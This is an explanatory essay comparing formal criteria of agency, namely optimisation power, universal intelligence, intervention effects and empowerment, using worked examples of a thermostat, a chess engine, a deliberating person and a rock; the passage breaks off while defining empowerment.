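# Formal criteria for telling deliberate control from a thermostat's regulation and a chess engine's optimisation

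## The thermostat, the chess engine and the deliberating person

Agency is the capacity of a system to steer outcomes towards a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, take roughly this definition to be common to biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems. It covers a thermostat that steers a room towards a set temperature, a chess engine that steers a game towards checkmate, and a person who thinks before acting and steers many kinds of outcome. Most people would say that the thermostat has the least agency of the three and the person the most. They would attribute none to a rock that has rolled into a pipe and blocked it, though the rock also changes what happens next.

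The reason for the order is less clear. Success at steering does not justify it, because a thermostat usually holds a room closer to its target than a person working the heater by hand, and a modern engine beats any human at chess. Researchers in cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), the philosophy of action and agent foundations (the mathematical study of what agents are) have proposed formal criteria that might justify it. Some of these measure the result, some the pattern of behaviour, and some the process inside the system that leads to the action.

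### Where the examples come from

The attempt to define purpose without looking inside the object goes back at least to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to extrapolate from tracking data where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived.

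"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" classifies behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy of its output, and passive otherwise. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at some final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its orderly movement isn't directed at any final condition. Purposeful behaviour is then divided by whether it uses negative feedback, which means that the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. A frog's strike at a fly doesn't use feedback, because it is too quick to be corrected on the way. The last division is between predictive and non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. The cat's chase is first-order prediction.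 Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

The essay doesn't mention thermostats, but its scheme can classify one. The rock is passive. A thermostat, together with its heater, is active, purposeful, governed by feedback and non-predictive. A chess engine that looks ahead ranks higher because it predicts. The person is harder to place. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that humans might be capable of much higher orders of prediction than other mammals, but a chess engine also predicts well, and nothing in the scheme clearly ranks it below a person deciding about the heating. Their remarks on voluntary action come closer to distinguishing the person from the engine. They wrote that a person who lifts a glass of water to drink selects a purpose, and the muscular movements follow automatically, but they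 offered no test for when a system selects its purpose.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, moved attention from the object to whoever is trying to predict it. His example was a chess-playing computer, and he described three strategies, or stances, for guessing its next move:

- From the physical stance, the observer works from the machine's material state and the laws of nature. This would succeed in principle, at the price of tracing every electrical input through the circuits.
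- From the design stance, the observer assumes that each part does its job, and follows the program's instructions.
- From the intentional stance, the observer credits the machine with goals and information, works out the most rational move given both, and expects that one.

Dennett held that the best chess computers of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left the intentional stance as a human opponent's best hope. The choice of stance is practical, so an opponent may take the intentional stance toward the same computer that a redesigner treats from the design stance and a repairer from the physical stance. Dennett did not equate the machine with people, and he called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it only plays chess.

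*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, by the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979), made the thermostat a serious philosophical example by arguing, partly as a provocation, that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to one. McCarthy gave his thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and a single goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no belief about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo. He admitted that the ascription is of modest use, since anyone can understand a thermostat without it, but it does apply unchanged to thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. To avoid ascribing beliefs to everything, he preferred the ascription with fewer beliefs when two account equally well for a system's behaviour and changes of state, so a stone that neither changes nor behaves has none.

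Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes a chess computer as declining to take a knight because it knows that doing so would lose it a rook, and a thermostat as turning off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and extensively. He also raised the objection that everything would then qualify, even the lectern he was speaking from, which could be described as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. He replied that this description predicts nothing new, because everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its desires to fit, and the same reply applies to the rock in the pipe.

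Dennett did not think the thermostat and the person were on a par. The thermostat's mechanism would work just as well attached to a water tank or a train, so nothing in it is specifically about heat. If it were given an eye that could recognise shivering occupants, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is cold, and the ability to buy its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, each addition would reduce the number of other jobs the same machinery could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its internal states was left. He saw "no magic moment" along the way, only differences of degree, though very large ones. This is a real reason to rank people above thermostats, but its implications are less clear for a chess engine, whose workings are intricate but whose only contact with the world is the position on a board.

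Two objections concern how far we can rely on talk of belief. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains and Programs*, argued that running a program is never sufficient for intentionality, the property by which a mental state is about something. If he is right, a chess engine's program gives it no more claim to beliefs than a thermostat has, and any ranking of the two has to rest on something else. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, was more sympathetic but wanted a further condition, which he called unity. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and the goal of getting food unites these behaviours in a pattern that its physiology alone would not reveal. A thermostat has one mechanism that closes one switch, so a goal adds little to the explanation. Formal criteria are appealing largely because most of them can be stated in terms of probabilities,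 behaviour and causes, without deciding whether Searle is right.

### The four cases

Definite numbers make it possible to try each criterion on the same material.

The thermostat switches a heater on when the temperature falls below 19.5 °C and off when it rises above 20.5 °C. Between those points it leaves the heater as it is. Without heating, the room is equally likely to be at any of 16 whole-degree temperatures from 8 to 23 °C. With the thermostat and an adequate heater, the room ends up at 20 °C (to the nearest degree) whenever it would otherwise have been at 20 °C or colder, which is 13 of the 16 cases. In the other three, it stays at 21, 22 or 23 °C because a heater cannot cool it.

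The chess engine is given a position with 32 legal moves, exactly one of which is best. It searches the game tree, the branching structure of possible moves and successive replies, and plays the move that ranks highest.

The person sits in the same room and works the heater by hand. At the same reading of 14 °C, they may turn the heater on, put on a jumper because fuel has become expensive, or leave the room cold because they are going out in an hour. They weigh cost, comfort and plans, and can change how much each one matters. This is the standard case of deliberate control, in which the system chooses an action because of the result it expects and how much it currently values that result.

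A rock rolls down a bank, happens to fit the mouth of a pipe, and stops the flow of water. Few rocks would have fitted, and the consequences may be large. The rock has no sensor and no alternative course of action. Nobody put it there either, whereas a stopper or a bottle cap fits because someone designed it to.

### Policies, utility functions and interventions

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) defines it as a probability distribution over the next action given the whole history of past observations and actions. The history matters for the thermostat because, at a reading of exactly 20 °C, the heater may be on or off, depending on which threshold the temperature crossed last. Given the history, the thermostat's policy assigns probability 1 to a single action.

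A utility function scores outcomes, and an observer uses it to specify the goal they attribute to a system. For the thermostat, one candidate gives 1 to any moment when the room is between 19.5 and 20.5 °C and 0 to any other. Another subtracts points in proportion to the distance from 20 °C. The device doesn't have to store either function, and an observer may not be able to tell from its behaviour which one fits better. Similarly, Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple descriptions of it. They turn that comparison into a Bayesian calculation.

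Some criteria also need a way to say what causes what. A structural causal model is a set of equations, one for each variable, that say how its direct causes and chance fix its value. A small model of the heated room has three variables. *W* is the temperature the room would have without heating, *H* is the number of degrees the heater adds over the day, and *T* is the temperature that results:

- *W* is equally likely to be any whole number from 8 to 23
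- *H* = max(0, 20 − *W*)
- *T* = *W* + *H*

The second equation describes what the thermostat does, summarising a day of switching on and off. A fuller model would have a separate copy of each variable for every moment, because the thermostat repeatedly reads the current temperature.

An intervention, written do(*X* = *x*), sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, the chosen value replaces the variable's equation. This differs from observing the same value. If an observer sees that the heater has added 12 degrees, the room must be at 20 °C, because the heater adds that much only when *W* is 8. If someone instead disconnects the thermostat and forces the heater to add 12 degrees, which is do(*H* = 12), the weather is unaffected. *W* may still be anything from 8 to 23, so the room ends up between 20 and 35 °C, with a 1 in 16 chance of being at 20 °C.

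McCarthy treated claims about "what would have happened if" similarly. Suppose *u* depends on *x*, *y* and *z*, and equals 3 when all three are 1 and 5 when *x* is 2 and the others are still 1. The claim that *u* would have been 5 if *x* had been 2 assumes that *y* and *z* stay the same. He warned that a critic can always reply that *y* would have changed too. Because the world, unlike a model, usually doesn't divide neatly into separate components, such a claim has a definite truth value only within a model that both sides accept. A structural causal model settles part of that dispute in advance, because its equations specify which other variables respond to the change.

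He needed this apparatus to define a deliberate action as an output that would have been different if the machine's intentions had been different. This definition may be too broad. The thermostat switched the heater on in a 17 °C room, but would have left it off if its dial had been set to 15 °C. If the dial setting counts as an intention, switching the heater on was deliberate. To exclude such cases, either "intention" has to mean something more demanding than a setting, or the definition needs a second condition.

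### Bits and entropy

Small probabilities are awkward to compare, so several criteria express them in bits. An event of probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, the number of times one would have to halve the possibilities to reach it. An unheated room has a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, of being at 20 °C. A move drawn at random from 32 chess moves has a probability of 1/32, or 5 bits, of being the best one.

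Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is by averaging the number of bits over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The unheated room has an entropy of 4 bits, because all 16 temperatures are equally likely. With the thermostat running, 20 °C has probability 13/16 and the three warmer temperatures 1/16 each, which gives an entropy of about 0.99 bits. Entropy doesn't depend on which temperatures are the likely ones, so a faulty thermostat that drove every room to 35 °C would reduce it to zero.

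### What a good criterion must do

A criterion has to exclude the rock, or at least give it a score of zero. This is hard if the criterion is based only on results, because a snug fit is an improbable result. Asking whether the thing has a goal doesn't help either, because, as Abel and colleagues point out, one can credit a rock with the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock.

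The criterion should put the thermostat, the engine and the person in the expected order, and give a reason for that order that does not just restate it. Scoring systems by how deliberately they act would produce the right order without explaining it. Complexity is an independent measure, but McCarthy pointed out that it is harder to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars than to thermostats, even though cars are more complex. If a well-motivated criterion reversed two of the cases, the intuitive order might be wrong, but it is more likely that the criterion measures something other than agency.

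One criterion may not be enough to distinguish the thermostat from the chess engine and the engine from the deliberating person. The thermostat and the engine seem to differ in what happens before they act, since the engine evaluates moves it will never play, while the thermostat responds only to the current reading. The engine and the person both compare alternatives, so the difference between them is probably whether the goal itself is open to decision. The engine cannot decide to let a child win, but a person can decide that this month the fuel bill matters more than a warm room.

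*Selection vs Control*, an essay on what counts as an optimiser, gives some support for treating the gaps separately. Its examples run from bottle caps, which have no meaningful sensors or actuators, through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs, and it explicitly avoids naming any one distinction as the true one. A guided missile may have a simple world model, from which it can work out where its target is going, yet steer by a fixed formula without comparing options. The step from thermostat to chess engine therefore involves at least two differences, a model and a search, and a criterion that detects one can miss the other. The examples stop at chess programs and do not include a deliberating person.

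## Optimisation power, or how small a target the system hits

A system that steers well brings about results that would rarely happen by chance. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, turned this idea into a number. An observer lists the possible outcomes and ranks them by the system's preferences. The observer then works out how likely it is that a random draw would do at least as well as the system did. Optimisation power is that probability in bits:

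OP(*x*) = −log₂ *P*(an outcome at least as good as *x*)

With eight equally likely outcomes, reaching the best one scores 3 bits, because a random draw would match it one time in eight. The second best scores 2 bits. The worst scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good. A system that scores 20 bits has reached an outcome that a random draw would match or beat about one time in a million.

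Yudkowsky illustrated this with a Toyota Corolla. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange its atoms would make a car at all, so the Corolla is a very small target even though better cars are possible. The probabilities come from a baseline, which *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains as how surprising the result would be without optimisation. The calculation doesn't include what happens inside the system.

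### The thermostat overtakes the engine

Suppose a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C in cold weather, and an observer who ranks temperatures by their closeness to 20 °C reads the thermometer once an hour. An unheated room would be equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, only one of which is that good, so each reading of 20 °C is worth 4 bits. The probabilities of independent results multiply, so their bits add. An unheated room would show 20 °C at 24 independent readings with probability (1/16)²⁴, so the thermostat scores 96 bits a day.

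Choosing the best of 32 moves is worth 5 bits, so a chess engine that does this in 40 positions earns 200 bits for the game. The thermostat, at 4 bits an hour, reaches 200 bits after 50 hours. By the end of a 100-day winter it has 9,600 bits, as many as the engine would earn in 48 such games.

If we compare rates, the engine again scores higher, with 5 bits per move against the thermostat's 4 bits per reading, but this depends on the numbers in the example. In a position with eight legal moves, choosing the best one is worth only 3 bits. Yudkowsky noticed a similar ambiguity in Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which one can count as a single feat by its programmers or as a new feat in every game. If we count only the feat of design, the thermostat is also a single feat, and neither machine's score rises as it runs for longer.

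### What the score depends on

The figure of 96 bits is correct only if the hourly temperatures are independent, and they aren't. An unheated room that is at 20 °C at noon will probably be close to 20 °C at one o'clock. If its temperature were equally likely to stay the same, rise by a degree or fall by a degree each hour, keeping it at 20 °C all day would amount to 4 + 23 × log₂ 3, or about 40 bits. If the weather fixed one temperature for the day, keeping it at 20 °C would amount to 4 bits, and the thermostat would need more than 50 days to exceed the total for a game of chess.

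The score also depends on how finely the observer divides the outcomes. A thermometer that shows tenths of a degree has 160 possible readings instead of 16, so a reading of exactly 20.0 °C is worth 7.3 bits. Finer divisions can raise the score without limit. The discussion of *Draft: Introduction to Optimization* includes the example of a result that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with 0 as the best, where hitting exactly 0 is worth infinitely many bits. Coarser divisions lower the score. If an observer distinguishes only a win, a draw and a loss, and takes them to be equally likely, the engine's score for the whole game falls from 200 bits to 1.6.

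The preference order matters at least as much. A person who leaves the room at 14 °C because they are going out scores 0.7 bits on the thermostat's ranking, since ten of the 16 temperatures are at least as close to 20 °C. But if the person thinks heating an empty room is a waste, 14 °C may be the best available result on their own ranking. The observer therefore has to decide what the person wants before calculating their optimisation power.

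That lets an observer invent preferences after the event. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, so a mind that wanted that sequence would have scored 30 bits. Similarly, if one rock in 1,024 would have fitted the pipe, a rock credited with the goal of blocking it scores 10 bits, as much as two perfect chess moves. Yudkowsky's answer was that attributing a goal is worthwhile only if it shortens the total description of what happens. Specifying the coin sequence takes 30 bits and saves 30, so nothing is gained. Specifying the thermostat's target takes 4 bits once and saves 4 bits at every reading. The rock blocks the pipe only once, so stating its supposed goal doesn't shorten the description. This excludes the rock, but only through a test of prediction that the observer has to add to the measure.

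### The missing optimiser

A baseline "without optimisation" is hard to specify. Altair (2012), in *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power*, asked whether it means that the optimiser's matter is gone, that the matter is present but inactive, or that the optimiser never existed. The answer greatly affects the result. If removing the chess engine means that nobody moves and the clock runs out, every legal move has a baseline probability of zero, and even a blunder scores infinitely many bits if it is better than forfeiting.

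A reader of Altair's essay suggested replacing the optimiser's output with random noise, which gives the engine its 5 bits per move. Altair replied that noise is often destructive, because a car with random controls jerks about and hits things, whereas a car that does nothing stays still. A third baseline is ordinary competence. Yudkowsky observed that people discount solutions that seem obvious because their own minds find them without apparent effort. If the baseline is a club player who finds the best move half the time, each of the engine's moves is worth 1 bit, and the thermostat accumulates more bits in under half a day than the engine does in the whole game.

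*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes the default distribution an explicit input that describes what one would expect if the system did nothing or took some default action. It also scores an action by the average optimisation power of its possible outcomes. The thermostat can't cool the room on the three warmest days, so its average over all 16 kinds of weather is 3.6 bits. An unheated room averages 1.2 bits. About a third of the thermostat's score therefore comes from favourable weather, which is a reason to compare outcomes with and without the system.

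Some readers of that essay doubted that a measure based on surprise could describe the system at all. They argued that someone who fully understands an algorithm is never surprised by its output, so greater knowledge would seem to make the output less optimised. The reply was that the measure uses how surprising the output would be if there were no optimiser, so the observer's knowledge of the optimiser doesn't affect it. This answers the objection as stated, but another reader pointed out that finding the right default distribution is then almost the whole problem. *Selection vs Control* adds that this is harder for a controller such as the thermostat, which only ever takes one path, than for a search over listed options.

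### Armstrong's objections

*Selection vs Control* also cites a summary of the measure's faults by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk. The paper regards these faults as technical issues that better formulae might fix, but at least one is more serious.

Armstrong noted that the measure scores what a system achieves in its actual circumstances, so an idiot king has more optimisation power than a brilliant peasant. He didn't regard this as a fault, since we may well want to know how powerful a system really is, but it is a fault in a criterion of agency. The same thermostat scores 4 bits when wired to an adequate heater and much less when the heater is too weak to warm the room, although the thermostat does the same thing in both cases.

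The score also doesn't reliably reflect how difficult the goal is. A system whose goal is to write a brilliant sonnet, and which can do so, scores higher than an identical system whose goal is to write one in the Andromeda galaxy, which it cannot reach. Adding useless alternatives raises the score without making the task any harder. Armstrong's example, which he credited to another critic, is a machine that prints a number and ranks smaller numbers higher. It prints 0, which is worth 33 bits on a printer with ten digits and 66 bits on a printer with twenty. Similarly, the score for the chess engine's best move rises to 12 bits if the observer counts all 4,032 ordered pairs of squares as possible moves, instead of the 32 legal ones.

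His objection about gambles is that a ranking of outcomes contains too little information to determine how good a gamble is. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes, numbered 0 to 7 from worst to best. Outcome 4 scores 1 bit, outcome 6 scores 2 bits and outcome 7 scores 3 bits. A system that achieves an even chance of 4 or 7 averages 2 bits, the same as a system that achieves 6 for certain. If outcome 7 is ten trillion times better than the rest, the gamble is far better than a certain 6, but the ranking hasn't changed, so neither have the scores. If outcome 6 then becomes almost as good as 7, the certain 6 is far better than the gamble, and the scores are still equal.

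The natural remedy is to use a utility function instead, but *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes a difficulty. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change the agent's choices, so it shouldn't change the measure. A measure can meet this condition by counting utility from the worst outcome upwards, but the score then depends on that outcome, even if it has no chance of happening. None of the formulas tried in the essay avoids both problems.

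Armstrong's most serious objection is that the baseline compares states of the whole world, which includes the system itself. A state with a thermostat in it always differs from a state without one, so the observer has to decide which differences to ignore. This is easy for a heated room, where only the temperature matters, but much harder for a person whose choices affect nearly everything around them. The observer still has to make this decision however the formula is changed.

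### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, not as raw bits of optimisation power. Efficiency and breadth each suggest a way to correct the order of the three cases.

To account for efficiency, he proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used. Evolution then scores worse than human engineers, who need far less time and material. The proposal also answers one reader's complaint that exhaustive search is usually the best algorithm if nobody counts the options it evaluates.

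However, this division can rank either the thermostat or the engine higher, depending on which resource is counted. Suppose that the engine examines a million positions for each move, while the thermostat makes one comparison for each reading. The thermostat scores 4 bits per comparison and the engine 0.000005 bits per position, so the thermostat is 800,000 times as efficient. If we count energy instead, and suppose that the heater uses 12 kWh a day and the engine's computer uses 0.2 kWh in a game, the thermostat scores 8 bits per kWh and the engine 1,000. The rock performs no computation and has no energy supply, so calculating its score would mean dividing by zero.

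Dividing by computation has a deeper problem. Thinking usually has diminishing returns, so a ratio of this kind penalises systems for thinking longer, which is strange in a criterion meant to rank the deliberating person highest. An engine that finds the best of 32 moves after examining a million positions scores 5 bits. One that settles for the second-best move after 100,000 positions scores 4 bits, which makes it eight times as efficient. An engine that picks a move at random averages 1.3 bits without examining any positions, so its efficiency is infinite.

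Others doubted that the division was needed. According to a reply in *How to Measure Optimisation Power* (2012), the measure already accounts implicitly for resources such as memory and computing time. For example, an engine that loses on time has reached a bad outcome, so dividing by its thinking time would count that time twice.

A comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) argued that something is a resource only if spending it means giving up something else the agent wants. On this view, efficiency matters for intermediate goals but never for an agent's ultimate goals taken together. Fuel is a resource for the person, who could spend the money on food, but not for the thermostat, which has no other use for fuel. This difference is real, but it exists because the person has several goals, and the ratio of bits to fuel doesn't show that.

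### Counting the breadth of environments

Legg and Hutter developed the other qualification, that intelligence works across many domains. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent and an environment take turns: the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. One of their illustrations would suit a thermostat, with a reward of 0 for "cold", 1 for "warm" and 0.3 for "hot". The agent's universal intelligence is

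Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum runs over every environment *μ* in a set *E*, and the symbols have these meanings:

- *π* is the agent's policy.
- *μ* is an environment, which gives the probability of each observation and reward after any history of the interaction.
- *E* contains every environment that a computer program could specify and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
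- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *μ*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine.

Each additional bit of program length halves the weight 2^(−*K*(*μ*)). There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments to reward agents for applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations.

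A chess engine scores almost nothing on this formula. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, chess has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and perfect play can't add more than that to the engine's total. The engine is hardly any use in other environments. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it, whereas Garry Kasparov, the champion it played, would still be formidable. They rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner, which keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action and observation, takes the action with the best record 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random.

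The thermostat may well outscore the engine again. If a program for the heated room needs only 100 bits, success there counts 2⁹⁰⁰ times as much as success at chess. Neither machine learns, so which scores higher would depend mostly on how well their fixed responses worked in other simple environments. Even the rock, treated as a policy with a single action, scores above zero, because some environments give full reward whatever the agent does.

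Foresight raises the score. In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a slide gets a small reward for resting and none for climbing, but sliding down then earns 16 times what resting would have earned at that step. An agent that looks one reward ahead mostly rests, while one that looks two ahead climbs. An agent with a fixed rule to always climb would earn the same reward as the one that looks two ahead, so only success across many environments is evidence of planning.

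Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) therefore treats the formula as a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measurements of Collective Machine Intelligence* (2013) reports the criticism that the formula gives very high weight to the simplest problems and doesn't use an actual measure of difficulty. Legg and Hutter had deliberately chosen complexity over difficulty, because an intricate environment can be easy and Occam's razor concerns how simple a hypothesis is.

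The choice of reference machine is a more damaging problem. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) describes his earlier proof that, for any environment, some reference machine lets that environment dominate the score. For example, a machine could run chess when given the one-bit program 0 and require every other program to begin with a 1 followed by twenty zeros. Chess would then have a weight of 1/2, all other environments together would have less than one in a million, and Deep Blue would be among the most intelligent agents possible. Legg and Hutter argued that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a constant, which is small for reasonable machines. Hibbard mentions their suggestion of choosing the universal machine with the fewest states, which would exclude contrived machines like the chess one.

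On any reasonable machine, a person would probably score well above both the thermostat and the engine, because people can learn new games and unfamiliar heating systems. Legg and Hutter, however, expected humans to exploit very simple environments but thought that some learning algorithms might rival them in more complex ones. The score applies to a whole policy, not to a particular action, so it is the same whether the person turned on the heater after weighing the cost of fuel or out of habit.

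## The effect of the system's interventions on outcomes

On a mild day a room may reach 20 °C with or without a thermostat, and optimisation power gives the thermostat bits for that day all the same. The intervention effect removes this credit by comparing what happens with the system and what would happen without it. For an outcome *G*, it is

*P*(*G* | do(system follows its policy)) − *P*(*G* | do(default))

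where the default is either that the system is absent or that it takes some fixed action. Both probabilities refer to the same weather and the same heater, and only the system's behaviour differs.

The thermostat raises the chance of 20 °C from 1 in 16 to 13 in 16, so its effect, the difference between the two, is 12/16, or 0.75. A device that could also cool the room would raise the chance to nearly 1, an effect of about 0.94. When the observer added up bits, the thermostat overtook the chess engine just by running for longer. It can't do that under this measure, because the effect can never exceed 1.

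The thermostat's measured effect still depends on the choice of default. If the heater stays off without the thermostat, the thermostat makes the room 4.9 degrees warmer on average. If the default is a jammed heater that adds 12 degrees every day, the same thermostat makes the room 7.1 degrees cooler on average. It raises the chance of 20 °C by 0.75 with either default, but only because the room happens to reach 20 °C in one case out of 16 under both.

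If the default for the chess engine is a random legal move, the engine's effect on the chance that the best move is played is 31/32, or about 0.97. If the default is the club player's move, the effect is 0.5. The person can score lower than either machine. When they deliberately leave an empty room at 14 °C, the temperature is what it would have been without them, so their decision has no effect on it.

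### Friedman's thermostat

These effects are easy to calculate in a model, but an observer of a real house often has only a record of what happened, and that record is misleading when the room is well controlled. The standard example is named after the economist Milton Friedman. *The Fed's Thermostat* (Friedman, 2003) compares American inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation afterwards to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat. To keep prices stable, the central bank had to vary the quantity of money to offset changes in output and in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands.

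*The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* quotes another economist, Nick Rowe, on the statistical consequence. A house with a good thermostat burns more oil when it is cold outside, so oil use and outdoor temperature are strongly negatively correlated. Neither is correlated with the indoor temperature, which hardly changes. In Rowe's example, one econometrician concludes that burning oil cools the outdoors, and another concludes that warm weather reduces the burning of oil. Both mistakenly conclude that burning oil has no effect on the indoor temperature, so they switch off the furnace.

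*Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021) sets out a linear version of the problem, which a few numbers can illustrate. Suppose that the unheated room would be at *W* = 10 or 18 °C, and the controller adds *H* = 20 − *W* degrees of heating. Draughts and sunshine, which the controller ignores, change the temperature by *E* = −1 or +1. The resulting temperature is *T* = *W* + *H* + *E*, and four equally common kinds of day cover every combination:

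| Unheated room, *W* | Heating, *H* | Draughts and sun, *E* | Resulting temperature, *T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | +1 | 21 |
| 10 | 10 | −1 | 19 |
| 18 | 2 | +1 | 21 |
| 18 | 2 | −1 | 19 |

The room averages 20 °C on days with 10 degrees of heating and also on days with 2, so the correlation between *H* and *T* is zero. If someone disconnects the controller and sets the heater by hand, the room averages 24 °C under do(*H* = 10) and 16 °C under do(*H* = 2). Eight extra degrees of heating therefore make the room eight degrees warmer, but the table does not show this effect.

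Imperfect control can even make the correlation between heating and room temperature negative. A controller that makes only half the correction adds 5 degrees when *W* is 10 and 1 degree when *W* is 18. The room then averages 15 °C on the days with more heating and 19 °C on the days with less, as if the heater cooled it. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation* reports a similar result from the economist Levis Kochin, that policymakers who are unsure how strongly their instrument works should use it cautiously, and that this caution produces a negative correlation between the instrument and its target.

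Random errors are more helpful. Suppose the controller aims for the full correction but adds one degree too many or too few, at random. The correlation between *H* and *T* rises to 0.17. Fitting a straight line to those two variables alone still gives an estimate of only 0.06 degrees of warming per degree of heating. But an analyst who includes *W* gets the right answer, as *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* points out, because the heating now varies between days with the same weather. With perfect control, the heating never varies between such days, so no amount of data can separate its effect from the weather's.

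To separate a controller's effect from the effects of disturbances, an observer needs a record of nearly everything that the controller compensates for. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a controller that held a variable steady against a randomly changing disturbance. The controller's output had a correlation of 0.002 with the variable it controlled and −0.999 with the disturbance, which it did not sense. In another run, the observer could measure a part of the disturbance that made up 90% of its variance. The controlled variable was exactly the sum of the output and the whole disturbance, but its correlation with the sum of the output and the measured part was only 0.13. Kennaway concluded that control systems persistently violate faithfulness, which is in effect the assumption that there is "no causation without correlation". Many statistical methods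 for discovering causes rely on this assumption.

The experimenter therefore has to intervene rather than just observe, and has to intervene in the right place. In Kennaway's example, a candle beside a room thermostat warms it, so the thermostat reduces the heating and the rest of the room gets colder. An experimenter who tries to set a temperature that something else is controlling must overpower the controller, or the attempt becomes one more disturbance. The intervention effect avoids this difficulty because it is defined by overriding the thermostat itself, not the temperature.

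### Large effects without agency

A large intervention effect is not sufficient for agency. A rock stuck in a pipe has an effect of 1 on whether the pipe is blocked, because no water flows while the rock is there and water is certain to flow if it is removed. This is the highest possible value, compared with 0.75 for the thermostat and 0.97 for the engine.

Kennaway considers a similar case, a nail that holds something in place despite the forces on it. He does not count the nail as a control system because it does not use a source of energy to keep a variable at its set value. That condition also excludes the rock, but it depends on how a thing produces its effect, which cannot be determined from the difference between two probabilities.

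The same difficulty arises inside the heating system. Removing the heater but leaving the thermostat returns the room to its unheated temperatures, just as removing the thermostat does. The heater, the thermostat and the wire between them each have an effect of 0.75. The comparison shows that the room's temperature depends on each part, but not which part controls it.

A positive effect is not necessary either. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* gives a counterexample to the definition that a system optimises for a goal if the goal does better than it would if the system did not exist or had its parts randomly rearranged. It adapts a kind of thought experiment that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced, in which someone acts on their own decision while a hidden backup stands ready to force the same act. In the essay's version, a fairly good Go player thinks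 carefully about how to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if he vanishes or starts to play badly. If the player would win 60% of the time and Shin 95%, the player's presence lowers the chance of winning by 35 percentage points, yet he is plainly trying to win.

One reply to the essay is that a player who only wanted his side to win would be making a mistake by not letting Shin play, though his moves might still score well for another goal, such as winning by himself or having fun. But the reply includes a concession that it is hard to allow for a mistaken agent, and this player doesn't know that Shin is there. Another fix is to replace the player's moves with random ones while keeping Shin out of the game. The effect is then positive again, but the observer has to know which backups to disable. Two thermostats on the same heater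 create the same problem, because removing either one has no effect on the room, while removing both has an effect of 0.75.

### What the system could do

A person who sits beside a heater and never touches it has no effect on the temperature, though they could change it. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) proposed a measure of this potential, which they call empowerment. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent could send from its actions, through the environment, to its own sensors at a later time. They compare it with mobility, the number of moves open to a player, which is a useful guide to good positions in games such as Othello.

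In information theory, this maximum is called channel capacity. For an action *A* and a later state *S*, as the agent's sensors register it,

Empowerment = max over *p*(*A*) of [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)]

- *H*(*S*) is the entropy of the later state, in bits.
- *H*(*S* | *A*) is the entropy that remains, on average, for someone who knows which action the agent took.
- *p*(*A*) gives the probability of each action, and the maximum covers every possible way of assigning these probabilities.

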